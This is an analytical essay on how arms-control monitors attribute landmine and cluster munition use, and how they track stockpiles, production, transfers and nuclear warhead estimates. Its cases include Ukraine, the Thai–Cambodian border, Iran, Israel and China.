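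Attribution can also rest on which forces stock the weapon. Ukraine has never stockpiled the PMN-4, a modern Russian mine, and does not possess the POM-3, which explodes when it senses footsteps. When deminers were clearing PMN-4 mines in April 2023, Mark Hiznay of the Monitor's ban policy team wrote on social media that it was easy to work out who had laid them. He then asked for the location, which he could not determine from the type of mine.

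Russia and Ukraine both have PFM mines, so stockpiles could not show which side had used them at Izium. But one rocket section had a Ukrainian word meaning "from" handwritten on its side, followed by a word connected with an organisation in Kyiv. A photograph posted online in August 2022 showed the same section, with the same batch, year, factory and handwriting. It carried the watermark of a Kyiv group that had given money to the war effort. In March 2023 a UN commission of inquiry found that Ukrainian forces had "likely" used rocket-delivered antipersonnel mines in the city.

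Stockpile evidence has other weaknesses. Armies capture and copy each other's weapons. Ukraine destroyed its POM-2 mines in 2018, but in May 2025 a Ukrainian soldier described on video the K2, a homemade, drone-dropped mine based on the POM-2. The country that made a weapon is also not always the one that fired it. In 2025 the Cluster Munition Coalition reported that North Korean cluster munitions had been used in Ukraine, but could not tell whether North Korean or Russian troops had used them. A year later it attributed the use to Russia, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026).

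Witnesses can establish when and where a mine appeared, but when a rocket is fired from a distance, few see who fired it. Witnesses may also have an interest in who is blamed. In Myanmar, media close to the army tend to publish incidents that they blame on its opponents, and media close to the opposition do the reverse. The editors found that few incidents appeared in both. The Los Angeles Times reported that both sides make widespread use of mines, so accusations against either side could be true.

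To get round this, the editors reviewed photographs of army-made mines that opposition groups had captured. They found examples for every month from January 2022 to August 2025 and from almost every part of the country. The photographs show that the army carried mines nearly everywhere it fought, but not that it laid them. Reports of people stepping on mines near abandoned army bases provide some evidence that it did.

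The last step is to consider the accused government's answer, which can change a finding if it shows, for example, that a mine is old or needed an operator to set it off. Ukraine gave no such explanation for Izium. It maintained that it complied with its obligations, and in June 2024 it announced that its security service was investigating the use of mines by "unidentified military personnel". Its delegation told the campaign that nobody could say for certain who was responsible until the investigation ended. By late 2025, Ukraine had not reported a result.

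### What "used", "indications" and "alleged" mean

The editors' choice of words indicates how much of this chain they consider complete. The pattern is roughly as follows.

| Wording | What it usually means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Used", "documented", "confirmed" | The editors accept that the act took place and that the named force was responsible | Russia in Ukraine |
| "Credible information" | Strong evidence of both, but no admission or completed official inquiry | Ukraine at Izium |
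| "Indications" | Several pieces of evidence point to a force, but something is missing, such as the exact location | Ukraine's drone-dropped mines, in the 2025 report |
| "Alleged", "accused" | Somebody else makes the claim, and the editors pass it on without adopting it | Cambodia, in the 2025 report |
| "Unable to verify", "unconfirmed" | The editors could not establish whether the claim is true | Israel's use of cluster munitions, in the 2026 report |
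| Use without a named user | The act is established, but the force responsible is unknown | Cluster munitions in Mali in 2026 |

A case becomes better established when someone supplies missing information, such as the location of a video, evidence from a source with no stake in the outcome, or an admission. This happened quickly with Cambodia's complaint about Thai cluster munitions. The 2025 report recorded that Thailand "appeared to admit" using them in July, and the 2026 report lists Thailand as a user. Claims that come only from one party to a conflict tend to remain less certain.

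The editors do not apply the scale consistently. The 2025 landmine report lists Ukraine among the states whose new use of mines it "identified", but its summary of findings mentions only "increasing indications". The summary also states that Iran used mines along its borders, but then says, in more detail, that "reports indicated" such use. The evidence against Iran came from border couriers, local human rights groups and incidents that followed patrols by the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The editors noted that it was difficult to know when the mines had been laid.

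This evidence looks weaker than the evidence against Ukraine, which included videos posted by its own soldiers, yet the summary used the stronger verb for Iran. One possible reason is that Iran is outside the treaty, so naming it as a user does not accuse it of a breach. The Iranian incidents also had victims and known locations, which the Ukrainian videos lacked. Readers need the country section as well as the summary to judge how certain a finding is.

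The campaign's press releases generally distinguish confirmed use from indications and allegations of use. In 2025, Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* described "indications" of use by Ukraine and "allegations" against Cambodian forces. UN News (2025) also kept these distinctions, using "confirms" only for Myanmar and Russia.

### Ukraine's drone-dropped mines

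By 2025 the case against Ukraine extended well beyond Izium. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed posts, videos and interviews about newer mines, many of them homemade. Ukrainians called one 3D-printed type the "Wing", while Russians compared it to a soap dish. A Russian soldier demonstrated an OZM-72 mine fitted with a motion detector and claimed that a Ukrainian drone had dropped it. The detector matters legally because it lets a passing person set off a mine that might otherwise need an operator.

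Some of the evidence came from the Ukrainian side. A February 2025 video on an account linked to a Ukrainian drone battalion appears to show mines falling on Russian trenches. In April 2025 a Ukrainian commander told *Le Monde* about homemade antipersonnel mines that his side called "ginger cookies". Soldiers have much less reason to invent a violation of a treaty that binds their country than to exaggerate their successes.

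The evidence on American mines was more complete. The United States announced transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. In January 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted pictures of its soldiers handling artillery shells that each hold 36 such mines. In June, Russian channels showed pictures of the same type of mine on the ground in Russia's Kursk region and in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Only the June evidence depended on Russian sources. The editors could not verify exactly where those pictures came from, and they wrote only of "indications".

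Others were already less cautious about attributing mine use to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch followed the Monitor and wrote in *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) that photos and videos "increasingly indicate" use by Ukraine. In the same week Mine Action Review, which publishes yearly assessments of clearance, referred to grave breaches arising from "Ukraine's use" of mines, according to a repost of its news item *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025). Even the Monitor's speaker at the Geneva launch said, in the UNOG recording, that the programme had been reporting new use by Ukrainian forces since 2022.

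The Monitor stopped qualifying its finding on Ukraine in November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised the new finding as Ukraine having "acquired, produced, and used" newly assembled mines, some of which drones deliver. The National (2026) quoted similar wording from the report itself. Neither explains which new evidence persuaded the editors. The conclusion is very probably right, since Ukrainian and Russian sources agree on it and Ukraine had already declared the treaty suspended. The unqualified finding came almost two years after the first videos of Ukrainian units handling or discussing such mines, and a careful monitor that cannot visit the front will often be this slow.

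### The Thai–Cambodian border

On 16 July 2025 a mine exploded among Thai soldiers on patrol near Chong Bok, on Thailand's disputed border with Cambodia. A soldier lost his leg in a second blast a week later, and four days of fighting followed. Three more blasts injured soldiers in August, after the ceasefire. Both countries are parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, so either would breach it by laying new mines.

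Thailand accused Cambodian forces of laying Soviet-designed PMN-2 mines. Its foreign ministry argued that the mines were new and that Thailand neither used nor stocked PMN-2s. On 4 August the Thai army also recovered 18 antipersonnel mines from a position that Cambodian troops had occupied during the fighting. Two were in the ground and 16 were in a sack among other abandoned munitions.

Cambodia denied laying the mines. Its officials said that the mines were old, that they lay in Cambodia rather than Thailand, and that no credible independent investigation had taken place. The claim that they were old is plausible in general, since decades of war left widespread mine contamination in Cambodia. But a British mine expert who had worked there told Reuters that the mines in the pictures had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia had suggested that floods and erosion could make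 old mines look newer. The expert answered that floodwater could not clean a mine and then bury it neatly.

His judgement is good evidence that somebody laid the mines recently. It is weaker evidence of who laid them, because the Thai military had collected the mines, and the photographs he assessed came from the Thai military and Reuters. The sack is harder for Cambodia to explain. It shows that Cambodian soldiers probably had mines, but not that they laid them on a Thai patrol route. Thailand's claim about its stockpile, if true, would rule out only Thailand. A fact-finding mission under the treaty could test both countries' accounts, and Cambodia could invite one. Thailand has taken the treaty's first step, a formal request for clarification, and Cambodia replied in October 2025.

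Another blast in November wounded two Thai soldiers and led Thailand to suspend a peace agreement, The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reported. A year later, according to The National, the Monitor's 2026 report still described mine use on this border as reported but not yet confirmed. Human Rights Watch's release on that report said mines were "increasingly used" in border conflicts involving the two countries, without naming a user. A reader who saw only the release would not know that the Monitor considered the matter unsettled.

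### American antivehicle mines in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and pictures of mines there appeared the following month. Open-source researchers reviewed and geolocated visual evidence of antivehicle mines in or near populated areas, according to the 2026 landmine report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). The evidence indicates that American forces "may have used" the GATOR system, which scatters mines from aircraft.

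Here the researchers had a place, an approximate date and a weapon type. Delivery from the air ruled out most possible users, but it did not single out the United States, because two allied air forces were attacking the country at the same time. "Possibly" seems the right word unless the American government acknowledges the use or somebody produces evidence that ties the mines to a particular aircraft or unit.

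Even a confirmed finding would not show a breach of the Mine Ban Treaty, because the United States never joined it and the treaty does not cover mines designed to be set off by a vehicle rather than a person. ReliefWeb notes that international humanitarian law still regulates antivehicle mines. The United States is also a party to an amended protocol of the Convention on Conventional Weapons that regulates the use of both antipersonnel and antivehicle mines.

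Some press coverage blurred this distinction. The National listed "possibly" the United States among the states reported for new use, in an article otherwise about antipersonnel mines and the treaty that bans them. Human Rights Watch left the United States out of its list of countries that had used antipersonnel mines, which fits the evidence better.

### Cluster munitions in Israel, Iran, Lebanon and Gaza

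In June 2025 the Israeli military alleged that an Iranian ballistic missile had scattered cluster munitions over central Israel. The Cluster Munition Coalition's report that year recorded this as an allegation. The 2026 report was more definite, finding that Iran used cluster munitions in Israel repeatedly that year, according to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary.

Physical evidence connects the two episodes. OSMP (2026), an online archive of munition images, has a picture of an unexploded Iranian submunition of unknown exact designation. Its analyst noted that similar ones were found after missile strikes on Israel in both June 2025 and March 2026. The match strongly supports the original allegation, although the Monitor's confirmed finding concerns the later attacks. According to Wikipedia's *Use of cluster munitions during the 2026 Iran war*, Human Rights Watch verified three attacks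 between 4 and 18 March 2026 and thought there had probably been eight between 1 and 20 March.

Allegations against Israel and the United States have not been independently verified. UN News (2025) mentioned reported but unverified use in Gaza and southern Lebanon. In The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), policy researcher Nicolo Scarpat said the Monitor could not independently verify claims of use by Israel in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, or by Israel, the United States or both in Iran in 2026. Mines Action Canada also listed claims against Pakistan and against Houthi forces in Yemen as unconfirmed.

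Lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that cluster munitions were not used. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) includes Iran and Lebanon among the countries where organisations believe or suspect that use in 2025 and 2026 left new contamination. OSMP's archive also contains material on alleged Israeli use in Lebanon in 2025. But suspected contamination does not identify the user, and in Iran even a confirmed submunition might not show which of two air forces dropped it.

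Differences in access may explain part of the contrast with Iran's attacks. Residents, police and journalists in Israel can photograph a fragment within hours and give its exact location. In Gaza, southern Lebanon or wartime Iran, bombing, damaged communications or state censorship may prevent this. If so, the Monitor's list of confirmed users will over-represent forces that attack places where people can report freely.

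The Monitor could not establish who used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. Mali is a party to the convention, and its army fights armed groups with support from Russia's Africa Corps, which may have supplied the weapons, according to Mine Action Review. If so, an investigator would only have to rule out the armed groups to hold Mali responsible. Mali would be in breach if its own troops had acquired or used cluster munitions, and it would also be responsible if Africa Corps had used them while under contract to it.

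### Allegations that the Monitor confirmed or corrected

Three recent allegations of mine or cluster munition use have gained support over time. Thailand appeared to admit using cluster munitions. Iran was also alleged to have used them, and similar Iranian submunitions turned up again in a second round of attacks. Evidence that Ukraine used drone-dropped mines accumulated from several sources.

A clear retraction is much harder to find. The nearest equivalent is a change to the claim that no party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had used the weapon. In 2025 the coalition wrote that there had been "no reports or allegations" of new use by any party since 2008. This was no longer true after use was reported in Mali, and the English-language releases in 2026 claimed only that there had been no *confirmed* use. The German summary, Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major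 Findings* (2026), kept the old sentence and reported the use in Mali just below it.

The correction withdraws an overconfident claim in the treaty's favour, not an accusation against a government. Retractions of accusations may be rare because the editors seldom name a user without good evidence, or because an annual report gives them little reason to return to an old claim. The next edition can omit an allegation that nobody can settle, which leaves readers unsure whether the editors rejected it or had nothing new to add.

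### How often the findings are wrong

The Monitor could accuse the wrong force or miss use altogether, and the record contains different evidence about each kind of error. The misattribution rate is the number of wrong attributions divided by all attributions, and the miss rate is the number of undetected uses divided by all uses.

The first rate looks low, but few findings have been properly tested. Later evidence supported the three allegations above, but they are a small sample and not a random one, because an allegation attracts attention when new evidence appears to support it. A proper test would compare the Monitor's attributions with the results of independent inquiries that had access to the sites and military records. By late 2025 the Thai–Cambodian dispute had led to a formal request and a reply under the Mine Ban Treaty but not to a fact-finding mission, and Ukraine had reported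 no result from its inquiry into Izium. The cautious wording also protects the Monitor, because if an allegation against Cambodia proves false, the editors will still have reported a Thai claim accurately.

Nobody can calculate the second rate from the reports, because undetected use leaves no entry and so the total is unknown. There are good reasons to think the number of undetected cases is not small. Human Rights Watch could investigate Izium because the city changed hands. Had Russia kept it, researchers could not have interviewed residents there freely, and Ukrainian deminers might never have photographed the rocket sections. For North Korea, the editors rely on media reports and the South Korean authorities. They group countries in the Sahel region of Africa together partly because reporting is scarce and independent researchers cannot easily get in.

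No party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions has been confirmed to have used these weapons since 2008. That is encouraging, and heavy use over a long war would be difficult to hide. But a single strike in a remote area could go unconfirmed, as Mali shows, so the lack of confirmed cases does not rule out isolated use.

Once a war ends, deminers could compare the types and locations of the mines they find with the Monitor's wartime reports to estimate how much it had missed in that area. The comparison would be imperfect, since deminers cannot always date a mine and some mines will already have exploded. Governments themselves are often unaware of contamination. In 2024 the recorded area of mined land grew in seven states party to the Mine Ban Treaty because surveyors found previously unknown mined areas.

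## How stockpiles, production and transfers are tracked

The Monitor's editors track stockpiles, production and transfers mostly through documents, such as declarations, tenders, budgets and export notices. A mine that explodes usually leaves a victim, and often fragments with markings, but stored mines sit in guarded buildings with other munitions, where neighbours can't photograph them. From the road, a factory that fills mines may look just like one that fills artillery shells. The officials who know how many mines an army holds often have to keep the number secret. Weapons fired in a war sometimes help as well, because their markings can reveal who made them and when.

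### What the parties declare

Of the Mine Ban Treaty's 162 parties, 157 report that they have no stockpile, and 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in breach of the treaty. The other three parties probably include Tuvalu, whose first report has been overdue since 2012, and Lebanon, which joined recently and has stockpiled mines in the past. The 94 countries seem to include some that have since left the treaty, because the number was the same a year earlier, when Finland and Poland were still parties. Both now plan to restock.

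The evidence behind these figures is uneven. In 2025, 67 parties claimed that they had never owned antipersonnel mines, apart from some for training, and usually the only evidence for such a claim is the government's word. Destruction is a little easier to check because it can involve outsiders. Greece sends its mines to a company in Croatia, where the government might notice if the numbers did not match. But nobody audits the first inventory, so a government that left a warehouse out of it could still truthfully say that it had destroyed every mine it declared.

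The finding against Greece and Ukraine also rests on the two governments' own reports, but here that makes it stronger, since a state has little reason to falsely report its own breach. In their reports for 2024, Greece listed 261,347 mines left to destroy and Ukraine listed 3,364,433. Greece's deadline passed in March 2008 and Ukraine's in June 2010. A treaty document published by UNODA (2025) describes both states as non-compliant.

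Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Handicap International reports that no party has any declared stocks left to destroy. The total covers only the stocks that governments chose to declare.

### Checking the declarations

The editors' simplest test is to compare a state's new report with its previous one. Sri Lanka declared 7,339 mines for training in 2023 and reported using 2,304 of them in 2024, which should have left 5,035. It instead declared 6,121, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines points out that it may have acquired more without reporting them. A similar comparison for Tunisia left 21 mines unaccounted for.

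Article 3 lets parties keep the minimum number of mines they need for training and research in detection and clearance. Together, 62 parties were keeping about 110,000 in 2025. Some report the same number every year, which suggests that they are not using the mines for training, and the campaign argues that this could amount to stockpiling. The 2025 landmine report lists Oman, Burundi, Cape Verde and Togo as states that have never reported using any, although its own table shows that Oman used 30 in 2024. Finland kept the most, 15,509 of an original 16,500, so it already had a small stock when it left the treaty.

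Ukraine's declarations can be compared with much outside evidence. Ukraine has reported the same stockpile of 3,364,433 mines every year since 2020, nearly all of them PFM mines. Yet in 2022 its forces probably fired PFM mines into Izium, in rockets that carry 312 each. If those rockets came from the declared stockpile, the total should have fallen. The declaration for 2024 lists only PFM and OZM-4 mines, both Soviet types, and none of the American mines promised late that year. The American mines may have arrived after the end of the year, so this mismatch is less significant.

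Ukraine told the other parties in June 2024 that its figure had not changed because it could not take an inventory until Russian forces had left its territory. Some of the depots may be occupied or in ruins, and the 605 OZM-4 mines were in Crimea when Russia seized it in 2014. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the figure shows what Ukraine had before the invasion.

The same report states in capital letters that nobody produces antipersonnel mines in Ukraine. Meanwhile, Ukrainian groups were raising money on Telegram for parts to make 10,000 of them, and one wrote in December 2024 that a workshop had started 3D-printing mines before the American decision. These posts are better evidence than the declaration, although people asking for donations may exaggerate how much they make.

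These comparisons are possible only if states file reports. In 2025 the editors could not count how many parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had reported, because the UN's online database had failed in September. A partial count is possible for the 62 states that keep mines for training. By August, 15 of those with fewer than 1,000 mines had no public report for 2024. Another six, with larger holdings, had last declared a total between 2004 (Djibouti) and 2020 (Indonesia). At least a third of the 62 therefore had no public total for 2024. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 106 of 112 parties have filed a first report, but only about half file regular updates. Cape Verde, Comoros, Guinea, the Republic of the Congo and Rwanda have never filed.

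### Joining and leaving the list of producers

Non-parties do not have to report anything, so the Monitor keeps lists of countries that produce mines or cluster munitions. A country that has produced the weapon stays on the list until it commits to stopping permanently, even if it no longer makes any. Singapore's only known maker of antipersonnel mines announced in 2015 that it had left the business, but Singapore was still on the list ten years later because its government had made no such commitment.

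Changes in the listing of the United States show how far the list depends on policy. The editors removed the country in 2014, restored it in 2020 after the Trump administration lifted a ban on production, and removed it again after a new prohibition in June 2022. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rolled back restrictions on American use of antipersonnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

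The list grew from 12 countries in 2025 to 15 in 2026. Human Rights Watch names Poland as one of the 15. The United States may be another addition, if the editors treated Hegseth's decision as they treated the 2020 one. The list covers only non-parties, so it omits Ukraine, even though the 2026 report found that Ukraine makes mines.

Five of the 15 appear to be producing or developing mines now, though the evidence varies widely: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea. For India, the editors search an online government procurement database every year. They found tenders for mine components between 2016 and 2023, including one awarded in September 2023. Their latest search, up to June 2025, found several tenders for dummy mines but none for parts for further production.

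In South Korea, the peace group World Without War files freedom-of-information requests. The defence ministry answered that no company had made antipersonnel mines from 2020 to 2023, but it did not reply in 2025. By then the editors knew that a company had displayed artillery-delivered mines at an arms fair in October 2024 and that the defence procurement budget scheduled mass production for 2030 and 2031. Markings on Russian mines found in Ukraine showed that some were made as recently as 2021.

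This method works best on governments that publish their tenders and budgets. In August 2025 the export centre of Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types of antipersonnel mine, and North Korea was laying mines on its borders until at least the middle of that year. Neither country is on the shorter list of five active producers. Both may be drawing on old stocks, but neither has a procurement website that would show new production. The shorter list therefore probably misses secretive producers.

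### How many mines non-parties hold

The editors believe that as many as 30 non-parties had stockpiled mines by 2025. They estimate that the five largest stockpiles hold about 45 million mines in total, including 6 million in Pakistan. The other four estimates are hard to date.

| State | Estimated stockpile | Date of the figure | Why it may be out of date or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26.5 million | None in the 2025 report | Heavy use in Ukraine since 2022 and continuing production |
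| China | "Less than" 5 million | 2014 | Unclear how China counts mines packed in containers |
| India | 4–5 million | None in the 2025 report | The army began receiving 700,000 new mines at the end of 2021 |
| United States | 3 million | None in the 2025 report | It sent an undisclosed number to Ukraine |

China's figure has had the largest effect on the global total. Before 2014 the Monitor estimated that China had 110 million mines. China then told the editors that it had fewer than five million, and they adopted the lower figure while noting that they did not know how China had reached it. Scatterable mines are packed in containers and spread over an area by rocket or aircraft, and China may count each container as a single mine.

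In 1999 the Monitor estimated that non-parties together held about 160 million mines. It now believes they may hold fewer than 50 million. If the older total included the 110 million attributed to China, about 105 million of the drop comes from revising China's figure. Some of the decline is real, since China, Russia, the United States and others have destroyed old mines. But China may have destroyed most of its stock, or the old estimate may have been far too high, so the decline can't all be assumed to be disarmament.

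### Israel's contract with the Pentagon

Israel's last manufacturer of cluster munitions, IMI Systems, ended production in 2018 after Elbit Systems bought it, according to a country profile by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The Israeli government never promised not to resume production, so the Monitor still listed Israel as one of 17 producers when it published its cluster munition report in September 2025.

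In the same month, the state-owned Israeli company Tomer signed a three-year, $210 million contract with the US Department of Defense for a new 155-millimetre artillery shell. Truthdig's *New U.S. Cluster Bombs Pose 'Severe, Foreseeable Dangers'* describes the shell, the XM1208, as carrying nine submunitions, each with 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The editors were right to keep Israel on the list, although the rule they applied also covers countries that may never make the weapon again.

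The Intercept (2026) first reported the contract on 6 February, about five months after it was signed, citing an online federal database of contracts that goes back 18 years. The cluster munition report first included the deal in its September 2026 edition, a year after the signing. The editors found evidence of new production in Israel during the period this edition covers.

Israel did not announce the contract, which was traced through the buyer's records in an American database. If Tomer had made the shells for the Israeli army, that database would have had no entry. Researchers may learn more about what a secretive state manufactures from the records of its more open customers than from the state itself.

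American records also show that in late 2025 the US Army asked companies to bid for contracts to make at least 30,000 XM1208 shells a year in the United States. Handicap International reports no evidence of new American production but says the available information suggests the country plans it.

### Transfers

From its first report in 1999 until late 2024, the Monitor never conclusively documented one state transferring antipersonnel mines to another. The first confirmed case was the American shipment to Ukraine, and the evidence was a US government announcement. Washington did not disclose the number or type of mines it sent.

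Governments sometimes have to disclose a transfer before it happens. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. The notice appeared in the Congressional Record just before the cluster munition report went to print, and the editors added it in a footnote. Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans transfers, so the notice gave other parties a chance to question Bulgaria before any weapons moved.

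Press reports are weaker evidence. Some described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, which is also a party to the convention. The editors could not confirm that the transfer took place. As far as they know, no party has transferred cluster munitions for a forbidden purpose since the convention took effect in 2010.

North Korea and Russia published nothing about their trade, and the evidence for it was the weapons themselves. At first the editors could not tell whether Russian or North Korean troops had fired them, so a transfer remained unproven, because North Korean troops could have been firing their own shells. In 2026 the editors attributed the use to Russia, which meant Russia had received the weapons from another country, and North Korea was the obvious supplier.

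Handicap International dates the use of North Korean munitions to 2025 but notes that it is unclear when they were delivered. Their use therefore first appeared in a Monitor report at most about nine months after it happened. The delay between delivery and the report could be much longer, since Russia may have stored the munitions before firing them.

### Polish and Finnish plans

When Poland and Finland announced plans to make mines, they could not yet lawfully do so. In March 2025, *Defense News* reported in a headline that Poland was interested in one million mines. In July, Finnish and Lithuanian officials told Reuters that their countries were set to start production. The 2025 landmine report, published that December, included these statements of intent.

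Polish officials expected that production could begin once the country's exit from the treaty took effect on 20 February 2026, Common Dreams reported, citing Reuters. The deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said Poland wanted "large quantities as soon as possible". By November the Monitor reported that Poland was moving to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, with production possible from the end of the year rather than February, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). That is more than the estimated stocks of Pakistan, India and the United States combined.

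Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028, The National reported. Other neighbours of Russia are not as far along. A campaigner said at the Warsaw launch of the 2026 report that Lithuania had begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about making mines, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026).

These governments had reasons to be open. They needed parliaments to approve the withdrawal and companies to prepare for orders, and a minefield deters an invader only if the invader knows about it. The Monitor cannot count on the same openness later. Poland no longer has to report its stocks, so once its factories start delivering, the public may learn the size of the order but not how many mines the army has received, laid or sold. Polish officials have already raised the possibility of exporting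 mines to allies.

### How long detection takes

The table compares the date of each act with the date it first became public and the date it first appeared in one of the Monitor's annual reports.

| Act | First public trace | First annual report | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli company signs contract to make cluster shells, September 2025 | About 5 months later | About 12 months later | US contract database |
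| North Korea supplies cluster munitions to Russia, date unknown | Unknown | Use in September 2025, transfer in September 2026 | Weapons found in Ukraine |
| Ukraine tests a missile with a cluster warhead, 2019 | Unknown | Producer list about 7 years later | Re-examined evidence of the test |
| United States sends mines to Ukraine, from November 2024 | Same day | About a year later | Official announcement |
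| Poland starts making mines, end of 2026 at the earliest | At least 20 months before | About a year before | Government statements |
| Finland starts making mines, 2028 | More than 2 years before | At least 2 years before | Government statements |

Part of the delay comes from the publishing calendar. Information that became public just before the 2025 landmine report's October cut-off would have appeared in it about two months later, but information that came out just after the cut-off would appear in the next report, about 14 months later. The average delay is therefore about eight months from the day the information becomes public. A government or journalist who needs to react quickly would do better to watch the databases.

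Laws or accounting rules require tenders, budgets and notices to Congress, which often appear before the weapon does. Physical evidence usually appears only after somebody has fired the weapon, too late to stop the sale. The Monitor took longest to list Ukraine's missile test, probably because a single test leaves little evidence and does not show that a factory is producing the missile.

The table leaves out acts that never came to light, so the true average delay is longer than the table suggests. Iran, for example, claimed to have stopped exporting mines in 1997. Between 2002 and 2004, deminers in Afghanistan told the Monitor that they were clearing many hundreds of Iranian mines from abandoned front lines of the Northern Alliance, an Afghan armed coalition. The mines were stamped 1999 and 2000, so they had left Iran after exports supposedly ended. The stamps did not show who had sent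 them, and more than twenty years later the Monitor still does not count the case as a conclusively documented transfer between states.

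## How the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts warheads and classifies states

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor publishes a new estimate of all nine nuclear arsenals every year, although nuclear-armed states owe outsiders no more information than mine producers do. Landmine Monitor's estimates of mine stockpiles outside the Mine Ban Treaty can be more than ten years old. Warheads are easier to estimate than mines because they need missiles, submarines or aircraft to carry them, and these are large, expensive and few enough to count. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's editors also judge whether the conduct of each of 197 states fits the TPNW. A government could confirm or refute a warhead estimate by opening its records, but it can accept all the editors' facts about its conduct and still disagree with their judgement, which also depends on how they read the treaty.

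### From launchers to warheads

The warhead figures come from the Nuclear Information Project of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Its analysts count each state's launchers using satellite images, military parades, budget documents and official statements. They then assume a number of warheads for each launcher and add any they believe the state keeps in storage. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses similar public sources for its own yearly estimates. It sometimes works from the capacity of particular facilities, which limits how much plutonium or enriched uranium they can have produced.

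The 2026 edition of the Ban Monitor breaks down its estimate of 620 Chinese warheads by type of launcher.

| Launcher | Deployed | In reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 10 | 230 | 240 |
| Mobile missiles | 12 | 276 | 288 |
| Submarines | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Aircraft | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 34 | 586 | 620 |

The submarine figure is the easiest to reconstruct. China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missile tubes each, so 72 warheads works out to one per missile. The 12 deployed warheads would fill one submarine, which fits the editors' view that China now keeps at least one submarine at sea. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. If each missile carried three, the six submarines would carry 216 warheads and China's total would be 764.

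China has built about 350 new silos, and in 2025 the US Defense Department assessed that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Putting a single-warhead missile in every new silo would take about 350 warheads, but the table gives only 240 to all of China's silos, old and new. The FAS analysts must therefore be assuming that many of the new silos are empty or hold missiles without warheads.

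Independent researchers found the three silo fields in 2021, using commercial satellite images. In June, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified about 120 construction sites near Yumen in Gansu province. The sites lay about three kilometres apart in a grid, and many were covered by dome-shaped shelters like those already seen over silos at a Chinese missile training area. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of FAS found a second field near Hami in Xinjiang, and an analyst at a US Air Force research institute found a third in Inner Mongolia. Hundreds of silos under construction in a desert are hard to hide, but finding them established only how many missiles China could put in silos.

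### How accurate the estimates are

The best test of independent estimates comes from the United States, which has occasionally declassified the size of its stockpile. In May 2010 it announced that it had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009, within a few per cent of independent estimates. In October 2021 it gave 3,750 for September 2020, when FAS's latest estimate was about 3,800. In July 2024, after two years of refusing requests, it gave 3,748 for September 2023, and FAS had estimated about 3,700 that spring. Both FAS estimates were off by little more than 1 per cent.

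These results are impressive, but the later tests were easier than the first. By 2021 the analysts could start from earlier official totals and adjust for known retirements. The United States also publishes far more about its budgets and weapons programmes than most nuclear-armed states. According to SIPRI, only three of the nine have ever declared the size of their stockpiles. An error of 1 per cent for the United States is therefore no reason to expect similar accuracy for China or North Korea. Agreement between FAS and SIPRI is little reassurance, because Kristensen has worked on both sets of figures.

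The 2026 edition puts the world total at 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 are available for military use. The other 2,442 are retired and awaiting dismantlement in Russia, the United States and France. Russia and the United States together hold about 86 per cent of the total.

The total fell by 144 from 12,331 a year earlier. The number of warheads available for use rose by 141, but dismantling reduced the number of retired warheads by 285. The editors expect that the total could soon rise for the first time since 1986. A total such as 12,187 is less precise than it looks because it adds up estimates with quite different margins of error. The editors recommend following each country's trend over several years.

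The evidence behind the estimates is becoming scarcer. The three states that have declared their stockpiles, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, now publish less. The second Trump administration has not continued the 2024 disclosure. The United Kingdom announced in 2021 that it would no longer disclose how many warheads it deploys, and France announced in March 2026 that it would stop giving an exact stockpile figure. The United States has published estimates of Chinese and Russian arsenals since 2018. Analysts can use these, but they come from a rival government that may cite them to justify its own build-up.

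The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, removes another check on the estimates. The treaty required the two countries to exchange data twice a year on their deployed missiles and bombers and the warheads counted on them, and the overall totals became public. Analysts could divide warheads by launchers to get an average loading and compare it with their own assumptions. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the regular exchange stopped that year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so no new figures are expected. It never covered short-range weapons or warheads in storage, for which the estimates were already weaker.

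### Grading 197 states

Article 1 of the TPNW contains eleven prohibitions. The editors treat development and production as one, which leaves ten to apply to each of 197 states, or 1,970 judgements a year. They use the labels "compliant" and "compatible" and their opposites, plus "of concern" for a state that shows signs of a potential breach.

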